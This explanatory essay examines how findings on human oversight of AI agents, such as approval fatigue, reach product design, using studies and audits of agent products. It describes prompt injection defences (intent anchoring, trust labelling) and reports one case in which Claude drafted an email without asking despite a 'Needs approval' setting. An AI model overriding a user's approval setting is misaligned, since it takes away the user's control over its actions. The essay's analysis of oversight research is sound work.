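# How AI safety research findings reach product designers, and where they get lost

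## Background: the people and steps between a safety finding and a product

AI safety research studies how AI systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. Part of it concerns human oversight, which is what a person does before, during or after an AI system's work to notice errors and stop or correct them. The results often bear on product design, because a designer decides when a system stops to ask, what it shows, and what it may do without asking. But few designers read the papers. Practitioners (the designers, user researchers, product managers and engineers who make products) seldom use published research, even when it is relevant to their work. Researchers call this the research-practice gap. For software, most of the writing on this gap comes from human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies how people use computing systems and how to design them.

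### A finding: people stop reading prompts they see often

Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated stimulus. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, measured it over three weeks of ordinary phone use. They built an Android app store, told 102 university students that it was unrelated to the research team, and asked them to install and rank three apps every weekday. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to refuse any app that requested one of four permissions they called dangerous, including deleting the user's photos and charging the user's credit card. The refusal rate for these apps fell from 87% to 64% over the three weeks.

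Ignorance does not explain the fall, since every student had passed a quiz on the dangerous permissions before starting, and in a survey at the end the students rated their concern about them at 6 out of 7 on average. The number of warnings does not explain it either, since they saw fewer than five a day. In a companion experiment, the same researchers showed people warnings in a brain scanner on five consecutive days. Attention declined over the five days and recovered only partly overnight. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), an earlier paper by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues that shares several authors with this work, reports a sharp drop in visual processing after only the second exposure. In both papers, people habituated more slowly to a warning that kept changing its appearance.

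The situation with these phone and computer warnings recurs with AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions such as running commands or using websites. Many agents show an approval prompt, which asks the user to allow or refuse the next action. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and surveyed 115. About a third of those who answered the questions on permissions said they had grown less careful over time, which the researchers compare to habituation to security warnings. This is usually called approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention after many prompts and approve by habit.

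### The steps, and who works at each

Before this finding can change what the user of an agent sees, a series of people have to do something with it.

| Step | What has to happen to the finding about repeated prompts | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Researchers run the study and report that attention falls with repetition | Academic researchers, researchers in company laboratories |
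| Advice | Someone restates the result as a thing to do, for instance to save prompts for actions that the user cannot undo | Authors of guidelines, science communicators, sometimes the researchers themselves |
| A designer's attention | A designer comes across the advice while working on a prompt and sees that it applies | Designers, user researchers |
| A design | The team works out which actions need a prompt and builds the result | Designers, engineers |
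| Release decision | Someone with authority over the product accepts the cost and ships it | Product managers, with engineers and other company functions |
| Daily use | People meet the prompts for weeks and still read them | Users, and the practitioners who watch how they behave |

Translation, the work in the middle of the table, means reworking a finding into a form that someone in another role can act on. The result may be a guideline (a short general statement of what a design should do), a design pattern (a reusable solution to a recurring problem, usually with an example), or a default (the setting a product uses unless the user or an administrator changes it). Uptake is the extent to which a finding or guideline changes what companies design and ship, so there can be none even when a whole team knows about habituation.

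Almost immediately after the warning study, the researchers' university explained the result in plain language. Its press release, BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), says of warnings that "the more we see them, the more we tune them out," and that slight changes in appearance help people heed them 20% more of the time. A designer can understand that within a minute, but would still have to work out whether a fix for phone warnings suits an agent that asks permission to run a command, and what it would cost to build.

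The people in the right-hand column work further apart than their job titles suggest. Stuart Reeves, an academic HCI researcher, wrote in *What Is the Relationship Between HCI Research and UX Practice?* (2014) that academics tend to assume a natural link with industry through which knowledge flows. (UX, for user experience, is the usual industry name for this kind of design work.) Their actual audience is mostly other academics, while UX professionals work on narrowly defined projects with tight budgets and have to satisfy clients and software developers. Even researchers inside a company tend to be closer to their academic colleagues than to their own firm's product divisions, according to *The Research-Practice Gap* (2010), a column in the magazine *Interactions* by Don Norman, who once headed Apple's Advanced Technology Group. Many AI companies also have responsible AI (RAI) staff, who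 work on fairness, transparency, safety and related aims. These staff may read the research, but that does not give them control over a product's release.

### Findings about models and findings about people

Some findings describe how a model behaves, such as how often an agent attempts an action nobody asked for. Engineers can respond by retraining or restricting the model, and the finding may no longer hold when the next model comes out. Habituation is a finding about people, so a better model does not fix it. A better model could even make it worse, because users have little reason to read a prompt when the right answer is almost always yes.

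*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tests how people supervise an AI assistant. Its 113 participants oversaw 18 actions in a simulated day of email, calendar and travel tasks. They all saw the same descriptions of the same actions, so differences between groups cannot come from what the assistant tried to do. One group allowed or denied every action. Another received prompts only when the assistant was unsure whether an action fitted the request. The third wrote standing rules beforehand, and the assistant followed these or asked. According to a summary by Salerno and colleagues, the standing rules blocked less overreach than either alternative, and people explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when prompted. The task took about 15 minutes, too short to show habituation over weeks. The experiment shows that a person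 can receive a prompt about a bad action and still allow it, which a test of the model alone would not reveal.

Product teams usually need evidence about both the agent and the people who use it. To decide how often an agent should ask for approval, a team has to know how often the agent errs and how many prompts a person will read before they stop reading them. Sometimes the two problems occur together. One developer in the interviews approved an action expecting one thing and watched the agent do another.

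### A model of the path from research to design

Colusso, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *A Translational Science Model for HCI*, tried to map how knowledge moves from research into design and where it stalls. *Theory, Experience, and Instinct* (2026), a study of UX leaders at large game studios, treats their map as the most directly applicable account for HCI.

Colusso and colleagues took the idea from medicine, where researchers had already divided the path from laboratory to patient into several stages, with a gap in each. Knowledge about a disease has to become a therapy, the therapy has to pass clinical trials, and clinicians then have to adopt it. Proof that aspirin prevents clots in individual patients does nothing for public health until doctors learn of the finding and prescribe aspirin properly. For their HCI model, Colusso and colleagues reviewed literature on research and practice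 in their own field and in others such as public health, management and education. They also held two rounds of interviews, first with six experienced HCI scholars, who helped them revise their questions and a preliminary model, and then with 37 other people, including designers, academic and company researchers, entrepreneurs and science communicators. The interviewers asked participants to comment on the current version of the model and revised it after each conversation. This is a sensible way to refine a model, but the interviews cannot also serve as an independent test of it.

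The model has three stages:

- **Basic research** seeks general knowledge without a practical end in view. For approval prompts this would be the psychology of habituation, for example the theory that the brain compares a repeated stimulus with a stored model of it and damps the response when the two match.
- **Applied research** answers a practical problem. The app store experiment belongs here, since it asked whether people heed permission warnings in daily life and whether a different design helps.
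- **Design practice** is the making of something for particular users under technical and market requirements, such as a team's choice of when a coding agent should ask.

The obstacles differ from one stage to the next. Basic researchers who want to try an idea in a working system often lack the skills to build one and depend on temporary help. One interviewee's project stalled for a year after the student who had programmed it graduated, leaving only the code. Basic research seldom reaches designers directly because they have trouble obtaining and understanding it, though they sometimes learn about it from popular psychology books and talks. Most people use "research-practice gap" to mean the gap between applied research and design practice. Interviewees described applicability as the largest obstacle there. A designer may find a paper, make time for it, and understand it, but still not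 know what to do differently.

Colusso and colleagues identify another gap within applied research, where groups with different traditions overlook or decline to cite one another's work. This matters for AI oversight because the relevant studies are scattered across fields. For example, Vance and colleagues published theirs in *MIS Quarterly*, an information systems journal that a researcher on AI agents may not usually read.

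Researchers also learn from practice. They look at existing products and their breakdowns to find new questions, and practitioners publish lessons from their own work. The obstacles are a lack of personal interest and poor incentives. The academics said that most of their colleagues do not bother, and practitioners said that intellectual property rules discourage them from sharing what they learn.

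Colusso and colleagues cite Roedl and Stolterman's finding that only 7% of the papers at CHI 2011, the flagship conference in human-computer interaction, aimed to support design practice. The figure covers one conference in one year, long before companies sold AI agents, and it measures what researchers intended, so it is not a rate of uptake by designers. The more recent *ReFinE* (2026), which presents a tool for bringing research findings into interface mockups, still describes published design implications as underused. Security researchers interviewed for *Human-Centered Threat Modeling in Practice* (2025) said that practitioners were unaware of relevant research, and one called the chance to turn findings into something actionable "pretty rare".

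The model fits AI safety less well in two places. HCI has no counterpart to the clinical trial, as the model's authors acknowledge, so designers may apply untested insights or ignore ones with years of evidence behind them. The model also ends at design practice, with no separate stage for the release decision or daily use, although one researcher in the interviews had learned that managers need to want a method before their teams will adopt it. That may be close enough for many research ideas, but it leaves out a good deal for safety findings, because a product manager can cut a careful design before it reaches the users it was meant to protect.

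### The dispute over the word "gap"

Writers on the subject disagree about whether "gap" is the right word. This matters in practice because each way of describing the problem suggests a different next step.

Norman holds that the gap between researchers and product teams is real and fundamental. The two groups need different knowledge and skills, and hardly anyone has both. Researchers look for general patterns, often by studying the difficulties that a technology causes. Product teams have to make something reliable and affordable that people will buy, and want to hear about benefits and new directions. Norman gives privacy concerns as an example of research that may matter greatly to society but does not drive the next product cycle. Product teams probably see much research on AI oversight the same way. Norman proposes a new discipline of "translational developers", who would restate findings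 in the language of development and business, and turn business needs into questions that researchers can study. A company that agreed would hire or train such people, who might, for example, read the literature on habituation for a team building an agent and tell researchers how interruptions affect that team's users. Norman argues from long experience and offers no data on whether such a role works.

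Gray, Stolterman and Siegel (2014) emphasize that ideas move in both directions between research and design practice. They interviewed interaction designers about their methods, including two that are also current in academia: affinity diagramming, a way of sorting notes into groups, and affordance, the idea that an object offers its user certain possible actions. In their account, research trickles down as designers adopt and adapt methods and concepts, and practice bubbles up as researchers draw theory from what designers do. Someone who accepts this would spend less effort promoting papers and more watching people work. Salerno and colleagues' interviews with developers give examples of what they might find. Some developers gave an agent blanket approval but kept credentials and sensitive code off limits. Others relied on a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what the agent can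 reach, and paid less attention to prompts inside it. Researchers who started from these habits might ask whether they protect people better than prompts do, while researchers who started from the warning literature would more likely ask how to get people to read prompts.

Beck and Ekbia (2018), in *The theory-practice gap as generative metaphor*, object to describing the relationship between theory and practice as a gap. The metaphor frames the problem and steers people towards certain solutions, so they tend to look for barriers and then propose bridges. Beck and Ekbia worry that researchers treat the gap as obvious and start solving the problem before asking how they framed it. Colusso and colleagues read them as preferring the picture of a continuum, which draws attention to places where theory and practice already support each other. That view suggests finding those places and building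 on them. For example, a product team may well include a user researcher with training in psychology who knows about habituation but has never had reason to mention it. Most of the people Colusso and colleagues interviewed named education as perhaps the most common way for HCI to influence design, and education works by moving people rather than documents.

Colusso and colleagues accept the continuum but object that Beck and Ekbia don't make clear how to apply it. Their own model keeps the continuum and marks several gaps along it. They also oppose Norman's proposal for a new profession. They argue that many people already do some translating, including company researchers, teachers and science communicators, and that translating between basic and applied research takes different skills from translating between applied research and design. They would rather coordinate and train the people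 already doing this work than create one new job.

*Translations and Boundaries in the Gap Between HCI Theory and Design Practice* (Velt, Benford and Reeves, 2020), a later study, gives some idea of how much work it takes to bring research into design practice. It distinguishes two gaps, one between general theory and a particular product, and the other between universities and industry. Academics also design things and companies also produce theory, so a person can cross one gap without crossing the other. The researchers spent five years trying to bring one of their own theories into the work of a 200-person UX division at a large British media organisation. A professor championed the theory with managers while doctoral students worked on live projects, and in hindsight the researchers thought this pairing was important for getting practitioners to care. They concluded that researchers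 can lead a translation, practitioners can lead it, or the two can produce it together. The company had wanted the theory from the start and gave them access, so a safety researcher with a finished paper and no contacts would probably have a harder time.

For approval prompts, the choice between these views depends on where the finding stopped. If an agent's designers have never heard of habituation, a translator of the kind Norman describes could help them quickly. If they know about it but the product manager won't pay for a redesign, a clearer summary of the research won't help, and somebody has to make the case in terms of cost, sales and risk. Describing a single gap hides this difference, which is a good reason to prefer an account with several gaps. This doesn't refute Norman's point about skills, since the person who can argue with the product manager is seldom the one who ran the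 experiment.

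## Checking which research has reached shipped products

"Reached a product" can mean that the product contains the mechanism researchers recommend, that its makers built the mechanism because of the research, or that the mechanism works on the people who use it. A product can meet one of these conditions and fail the others. Many agents show approval prompts, for example, but their makers could have copied the idea from phone permissions without reading any research. An agent that asks for approval every minute has the mechanism but ignores most of what is known about habituation. The methods in this section mostly detect whether a product has a mechanism. Evidence of where the mechanism came from is rarer, and evidence that it works requires studies of users.

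### Comparing papers with products

The most direct check is to compare what researchers propose with what products contain. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) did this in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, which surveys 21 agent products, 59 academic papers and 26 plugins that add security features, up to April 2026. They looked for mechanisms in which a person takes part, explicitly or implicitly, in a security decision about an agent, and sorted them into five categories.

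| Category | What the person does | Papers | Products (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope configuration | Sets which files, tools, networks or accounts the agent can reach | 4 | 16 |
| Runtime approval | Allows or refuses an action while the agent waits | 5 | 15 |
| Policy specification | Writes rules for the agent to follow | 13 | 14 |
| Trust labelling | Marks data, tools or agents as more or less trustworthy, so that the system can restrict what they influence | 8 | 0 |
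| Intent anchoring | Describes the task as usual, and the system checks the agent's actions against that description | 5 | 0 |

Scope settings limit in advance what an agent can do. For example, OpenAI's coding agent Codex starts without network access. Runtime approval means prompting the user to approve an action while the agent is running. Written policies range from plain-English instructions, such as those in the CLAUDE.md file that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code reads, to formal rules that a separate program enforces.

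Trust labelling and intent anchoring, the two categories with no products, mainly address prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes text planted in a web page or file for an instruction. With trust labelling, the system could mark an email from a stranger as untrusted and prevent its contents from determining where a payment goes. Intent anchoring compares the agent's actions with the user's request. If someone asks for a summary of a web page and the agent starts sending emails, the system can block that action because it doesn't fit the request. TaskShield, one of the five research designs, uses a language model to check whether each proposed action serves the task.

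Wang and colleagues interpret these counts as evidence that companies deploy different defences from the ones researchers study, and that people are indispensable to agent security. The table supports the claim about companies, but the claim about researchers is weaker. In their abstract, they say academics study trust labelling and intent anchoring most, but policy specification has 13 papers, as many as those two combined, and intent anchoring has no more than runtime approval. They base their claim that academics prefer automation partly on a separate tally of 41 defences, of which 15 use a language model to judge intent and 9 or 10 rely on people. Some research has no counterpart in the sampled products, but the counts don't show that this is true of most research.

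Products and papers in the same category can also differ a great deal. Most of the 13 policy papers propose precise rules that a developer, administrator or security expert would write, and in more than half of them a program applies the rules the same way every time. In several products, ordinary users write the rules in ordinary language, which none of the papers assume. Wang and colleagues also found that five policy mechanisms in products rely on the agent's own model to follow the rules, so an injected instruction might override them. The figure of 14 products is therefore not evidence that strict rule engines are widely used.

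The study's closer look at how approval mechanisms try to reduce fatigue is its most useful part for the finding about repeated prompts. The most common method in products is an "always allow" option, which stops further prompts about that action. Other products skip prompts inside a sandbox, ask once about a whole plan, or grant permission for a whole session. None of the listed methods keeps changing the prompt's appearance, the remedy that slowed habituation in the phone and brain-scanner experiments. Wang and colleagues also found no product that had adopted risk-adaptive approval, in which the system estimates the risk of each action and asks only about the dangerous ones, though they say Codex comes close because it asks when an action would cross the boundary of its sandbox. They cite a research prototype of this approach, RTBAS, that stopped every targeted attack in its tests while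 losing 2% of its usefulness. On this evidence, product teams have recognised the problem that researchers describe but have mostly chosen other solutions.

The counts depend on judgement and on what companies publish. Two researchers independently coded a random 20% of the papers and products and agreed on a scheme, then one coded the rest while the other made spot checks. For products, they used official documentation, engineering blogs, system cards (developers' reports on a system's abilities and risks) and public incident reports. A zero therefore means they found no description of the mechanism for any of the 21 products.

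### Testing the zeros

A finding that no shipped product uses a technique is the easiest of these results to test, since one counterexample disproves it. But it can be unclear what counts as a counterexample. If a company ships a classifier that compares an agent's actions with what the user asked for, someone has to decide whether that is intent anchoring.

Google announced something very similar to this four months before Wang and colleagues' cut-off date. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes the User Alignment Critic, a separate model that reviews each action Chrome's agent proposes and vetoes any that does not serve the user's stated goal. The critic receives only metadata about the action, not the unfiltered content of the web page, so a malicious page cannot insert instructions into its input directly. After a veto, the agent makes a new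 plan, and after repeated failures it can return control to the user. Google Cloud presents the critic as part of Chrome auto browse, the browser's agent feature.

Chrome's design closely fits Wang and colleagues' definition of intent anchoring, because the system judges actions against the user's request and the user takes no extra security step. It also works much like TaskShield. Their count may be correct for the 21 products they sampled, which do not include Chrome, but it does not support the broader conclusion that intent anchoring remains purely academic. Chrome is consistent with their other claim, that products keep people involved, because its agent is also designed to ask the user before purchases, messages and certain sign-ins.

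Claude Code, which is in the sample, is a less clear case. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the classifier in auto mode targets actions that are "irreversible, destructive, or aimed outside your environment", but a user can want an action that is all three.

The categories also overlap, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. One paper in their intent-anchoring category turns the user's request into rules, which makes it a kind of policy specification. TaskShield resembles runtime approval, except that a model does the approving instead of a person. Someone coding a similar product could reasonably file it under approval or policy, and the count for intent anchoring would stay at zero even though the mechanism had shipped.

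The count of zero products for trust labelling depends even more on the definition. Salesforce's agent platform labels data internally, but Wang and colleagues exclude it because users cannot see the labels. If they had included products with hidden labels, the total would not be zero. They seem to apply this requirement less strictly to the papers. In several of the eight papers, a developer or security expert assigns the labels, and nothing requires the end user to see them.

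Chrome's Agent Origin Sets raise a similar question. An origin is roughly a website as the browser identifies it. For each task, a gating function determines which sites the agent may read and which of those it may also click and type on. Data from the readable sites may pass only to sites where the agent may click and type. This is close to labelling sources by trust, except that software does the labelling. Parker adds that the first version tracks only the sites on which the agent may act, so even a detailed announcement can describe more than the company has built.

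In the same announcement, Parker says that CaMeL, a research design from Google DeepMind, partly inspired the critic. CaMeL gives different jobs to different models so that the one making decisions does not have to read untrusted text. Wang and colleagues list CaMeL under trust labelling, a category in which they found no adoption. Yet an idea from CaMeL had influenced a browser in the same year the paper was published, in a form that belongs in a different category. Anyone searching products for CaMeL as published would have missed the connection. This is a general weakness of comparing papers with products, because designers adapt what they borrow and seldom say where they got it.

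Using a product can reveal behaviour that its documentation omits. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 research proposals for user-controlled permissions with five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, which they tried out in May and June 2026. In the Claude chatbot, they set a permission to "Needs approval" and requested a task that involved drafting an email. Claude created the draft without asking, and the browser's console showed that the system had tagged the request as not requiring approval. When they asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their prompt, though a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of how the system works. Michael and Roesner concluded that a language model sometimes reviews actions under this setting without notifying the user. Someone relying on the settings page would have recorded that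 the product asks for approval at runtime and missed the automatic review, which seems similar to intent anchoring.

Products were also ahead of the research in one area. Only six of the 21 research proposals clearly let users change or revoke a permission after setting it, while most of the commercial agents offered some way to do so. Checking only whether research ideas appear in products would miss this.

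Source code can answer questions that documents and a few hours of use cannot. *Harness Engineering* (2026) examines the code of eleven coding agents and finds everything from almost no safety controls to several layers of them. It reports that when one of Claude Code's background sub-agents (helpers that the main agent starts) would normally ask the user for approval, no prompt appears and the system denies the action. A user would have trouble discovering this, and it matters to anyone studying how many prompts people receive. Code shows what a product can do, but not which settings people choose or whether they read what appears on the screen.

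### Auditing public documents

Most companies do not publish their agents' code, so outsiders usually depend on what the companies disclose. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 prominent agents, or 1,350 fields in all. They classed 23 of the agents as fully closed-source. The fields include who develops the agent, when it needs approval, how a user can stop it, and how the developer tested it. Seven of the researchers filled in the fields, each handling particular topics across all the agents, and at least one other researcher checked every entry. The Index describes the agents as of 31 December 2025. The researchers created accounts and explored interfaces where they could, but they did not test how the agents behaved.

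A University of Cambridge press release, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, lists 198 fields with no public information, or about 15%, while the paper gives 227, or about 17%. The difference hardly affects the conclusion, but it changes some finer comparisons. In the paper, agents for business workflows are missing more of the safety information than browser agents are (66% against 60%). In the press release, browser agents are slightly worse (64% against 63%). Chat agents have the fewest gaps in both.

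The empty fields are concentrated in safety, evaluation and impact, where 135 of 240 fields had no public information. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 13 of the agents show frontier levels of autonomy, but developers disclose a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of those: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Many developers instead publish tests of the underlying model. Those tests leave out the tools, memory and permissions that turn a model into an agent, which are the parts a designer can most easily change.

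The other nine companies may still have tested their agents. Staufer and colleagues write "None found" when they could find no public information and "None" when they confirmed that something was absent. "None found" can therefore describe a company that never evaluated its agent or one that ran a thorough evaluation and kept it private. An outside firm carried out penetration testing (a simulated attack) on HubSpot's Breeze agents, but HubSpot published neither the method nor the results. If HubSpot had not mentioned the test, the public record would contain no sign of it.

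The researchers tried to resolve such cases by giving every company four weeks to correct its entries. Only 23% responded, and the developers of just four agents made substantive comments. The silence is hard to interpret. A company with good unpublished results would seem to have a reason to mention them, but its lawyers might have objected, or the email might have reached someone who knew nothing about the testing.

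Anyone auditing products for a particular finding should likewise record whether they confirmed that the mechanism is present, confirmed that it is absent, or found no information. This matters for the Index's entries on stopping an agent, where Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents but none for four others that can act on their own. A researcher could settle those four cases in an afternoon by running the agents and trying to stop them. It is much harder to establish from outside whether a company ran an internal evaluation, and doing so may take a direct question, a contract that requires an answer, or a regulator with the power to demand one.

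A company can also publish a long evaluation without changing the product, and a page about approval settings may not describe what the agent does, as the Claude email draft showed. An empty field is still informative for some purposes, because a buyer who cannot find out whether anyone has tested an agent has no evidence to rely on, whatever the company did in private.

### Counting papers and patents

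Both methods so far start from products. Counting research output instead can reveal gaps where nobody did the research, which no product audit would detect.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classed 1,178 as safety and reliability research. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Company research increasingly concentrated on alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) and on testing and evaluation. Most of this work concerns models before release. Academics gave much more attention to ethics and bias than companies did.

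To see who studies AI in use, Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for terms about risky settings and effects, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and factual errors. Matching papers made up about 4% of all generative AI papers from companies (67 of 1,527) and 6% of those from universities (217 of 3,578). These totals include papers that aren't about safety, and the counts divide credit for joint papers among the institutions involved. Only four papers in the whole database dealt with moderation and filtering, which are among the most common safeguards in products.

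These figures suggest that researchers neglect deployed products, but they don't measure research on oversight. None of the search terms concerns approval, warnings or supervision, so a study of approval prompts would count towards the 4% or 6% only if it happened to mention something like hallucinations or persuasion. The sample also ends before much of the research on agents appeared, and it has gaps, including the main record of a well-known OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations. Companies may also study their products without publishing. Strauss and colleagues say that companies increasingly keep findings internal and that only the companies have full records of how people use their systems. A low count of papers, like an empty field in the Index, could therefore mean either that the work wasn't done or that it wasn't made public. The effect is the same for designers outside those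 companies, who can't use an unpublished study of how often users read prompts.

Patent citations give a rough measure of how industry uses research. US patent applicants must disclose earlier work relevant to their invention, including academic papers, and patent examiners can add more. In *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2023) used these citations to trace 23,432 papers published between 1980 and 2018 at four leading HCI venues. Patents had cited 20.1% of these papers, and 13.4% of papers across all 20 HCI venues they could include.

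That is high compared with most fields. By the same measure, patents cite about 1.5% of all scientific papers and 7.7% of biomedical papers. Other leading computer science conferences are a fairer comparison, and patents cite a larger share of HCI papers than of papers in general AI (5%) or natural language processing (11%), but a smaller share than in computer vision (25%). These numbers are evidence that industry does not simply ignore HCI research, but they probably overstate its influence, since lawyers and examiners add some citations to a patent's front page. Inventors are more likely to supply the citations in the body of the text, and only 4.1% of the HCI papers appear there, compared with 1.4% for science overall.

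The average also hides large differences between kinds of research. At UIST, a conference on new interface technology, patents have cited 60% to 80% of the papers published between 1990 and 2010. Patents cite papers on input devices and interaction techniques more often than theory or research on social or experience design. This makes patents a poor way to track most findings about oversight. Nobody can patent the fact that people stop reading familiar warnings. A company could patent a warning that changes its appearance and cite the habituation research, but a company that showed fewer prompts would leave no trace in patents. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses behavioural results and design patterns. Companies also patent many things they never build, so a citation is evidence that a company recognised the research, not that it shipped a feature based on it.

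The most discouraging result is the age of the research that patents cite. On average, the HCI papers they cite are 10.5 years old, with a standard deviation of 6.8 years. The median gap grew from about 5 years in 1989 to between 10 and 15 years in 2014. Some of that growth is probably because the data start in 1980, so a patent from 1989 could not cite a paper more than nine years old. The age of the newest HCI paper that each patent cites is better evidence, and it rose from under 5 years in 1989 to around 10 in 2011 before falling slightly. Industry seems to have become slower to pick up recent research, at least in its patents.

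At the average lag, the 2018 study of phone permission warnings would appear in patents around 2028. Companies have already designed their agents' prompts, and many have revised them more than once. CaMeL, however, reached Chrome within a year. It is a single case, but it had three advantages that a behavioural finding from a university lacks: it was a design for a system, people at the company that makes Chrome wrote it, and it addressed an attack that the Chrome team already regarded as its main new threat.

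### A hypothetical calculation of losses over several steps

None of these studies measures what share of findings gets past any particular step, so the numbers here are invented to show how losses combine. After publication, a finding has five steps to pass: advice, a designer's attention, a design, the release decision and daily use. Suppose that 70% of the findings that reach each step get past it. The share that passes all five is

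0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.168, or about 17%.

Of 100 published findings, 70 become advice, 49 reach a designer, 34 get into a design, 24 ship and 17 work in daily use. The people at each step could fairly say they act on most of what reaches them, but five out of six findings would still be lost.

In practice the steps are unlikely to be equally hard. If the rates are instead 90% for advice, 90% for a designer's attention, 80% for a design, 30% for the release decision and 90% for daily use, the overall result is almost the same, at 17.5%. But now it matters a great deal which step someone tries to improve.

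| Change | Share of findings that pass all five steps |
|---|---|
| No change | 17.5% |
| Advice rises from 90% to 100% | 19.4% |
| Design rises from 80% to 90% | 19.7% |
| Release decision rises from 30% to 40% | 23.3% |
| All steps except the release decision rise to 100% | 30.0% |

Raising the release rate by ten percentage points increases the overall share about three times as much as raising the advice rate by ten points, because the overall share is the product of the rates at each step. Adding an amount *d* to a step with rate *p* raises the overall share *S* by *d* × *S*/*p*, so the gain is largest where *p* is smallest. The last row shows that even with perfect research summaries, attentive designers and excellent engineering, the total cannot exceed the 30% that managers agree to release. A research group in this position will accomplish very little by spending another year on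 clearer summaries.

The argument holds only if a ten-point gain takes about the same effort at every step, which may be false. The weakest step may be weak because it is hard to change, and persuading managers to accept a slower product could take far more work than rewriting a guideline. If the same effort instead raises each rate by the same proportion, the choice of step makes no difference, because raising 30% to 33% has the same effect as raising 80% to 88%. The weakest step's only advantage is then that it has more room to improve.

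The rates can also affect one another. If researchers turn every result into advice, designers will receive more of it and may act on a smaller share. The target for the first step should be below 100%, because some published findings are mistaken or hold only for the students and phones in the original experiment, and designers shouldn't base products on them.

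## Deciding which oversight findings are firm enough to become advice

It is worth checking how firm a finding is before turning it into advice, because product teams spend time and money on every guideline they follow, and people may keep repeating a guideline long after the evidence for it is forgotten. Most recent studies of people overseeing AI are small, and a designer could easily misread several of them.

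### Five questions to ask of a study

- Who took part? Students, crowd workers and employees of technology companies may notice more or less than a product's own users. If the product is for everyone, a result from expert programmers is probably a best case.
- How real were the task and the stakes? A participant who approves a bad action in a simulation loses nothing by it. Experiments also tend to contain far more errors than a good agent makes, which may keep people more alert than they would be at work.
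- Did people catch more errors? Speed, satisfaction and confidence are easier to measure, and all of them can improve while people miss as much as before.
- Has anyone repeated the result? The best repeat uses new participants and a different team. It also helps if two studies reach the same conclusion by different methods, though they may turn out to have measured different things.
- Would the result hold with another model? New models make different errors, and usually fewer. A finding about human attention should last longer than a finding about the mistakes of one agent.

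The finding that people stop reading frequent prompts is fairly firm when judged by these questions, because some of the evidence comes from ordinary phone use and the finding doesn't depend on any AI model. But the phone users were students, and the research teams overlapped. For agents, the evidence comes mainly from developers' own reports.

A finding can be useful without passing every test, and how firm it must be depends on what happens if the advice is wrong. A team loses almost nothing by no longer treating users' confidence as proof of safety, even if the research turns out to be mistaken. It needs better evidence before removing half of its approval prompts, because that could expose users to damage they can't undo.

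### Faster reviews with as many missed errors

Magentic-UI is a research system from Microsoft whose agent browses the web, runs code and handles files. It shows the user a trace, a record of the agent's steps with screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find the agent's mistakes with such a trace. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

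In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once with the existing interface. One task was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer.

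The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a "specification", which was a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy and a list of the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification, though the specification took longest to review. People who missed an error often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. Each type of summary was tested on a different set of tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference.

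For the third study, the researchers turned the specification into a full interface and compared it with the existing display. Each participant judged eight finished tasks, four with each interface, and half of the agent's answers were wrong. According to the paper's abstract, the new design reduced the time people spent finding errors and raised their confidence, but did not meaningfully improve accuracy. The evidence for these three results differs.

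| Measure | Existing display | New interface | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time when the person caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence when the person missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

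The effect sizes are Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. The researchers count 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. The interval is the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. If it includes zero, there may be no effect.

On time, both intervals include zero, so the faster error-finding in the abstract could be chance.

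The accuracy percentages correspond to 35 correct judgments out of 48 with the existing display and 37 with the new one. Based on the averages reported for each kind of answer, participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so there was no measured improvement in oversight. The two additional correct judgments came from good answers that people had rejected under the existing display.

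That doesn't prove the design can't help. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in caught errors from 54% to 75%, a study would need people to judge about 80 wrong answers with each interface, even if every judgment were independent, and this one had 24. Participants could also use the web, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces.

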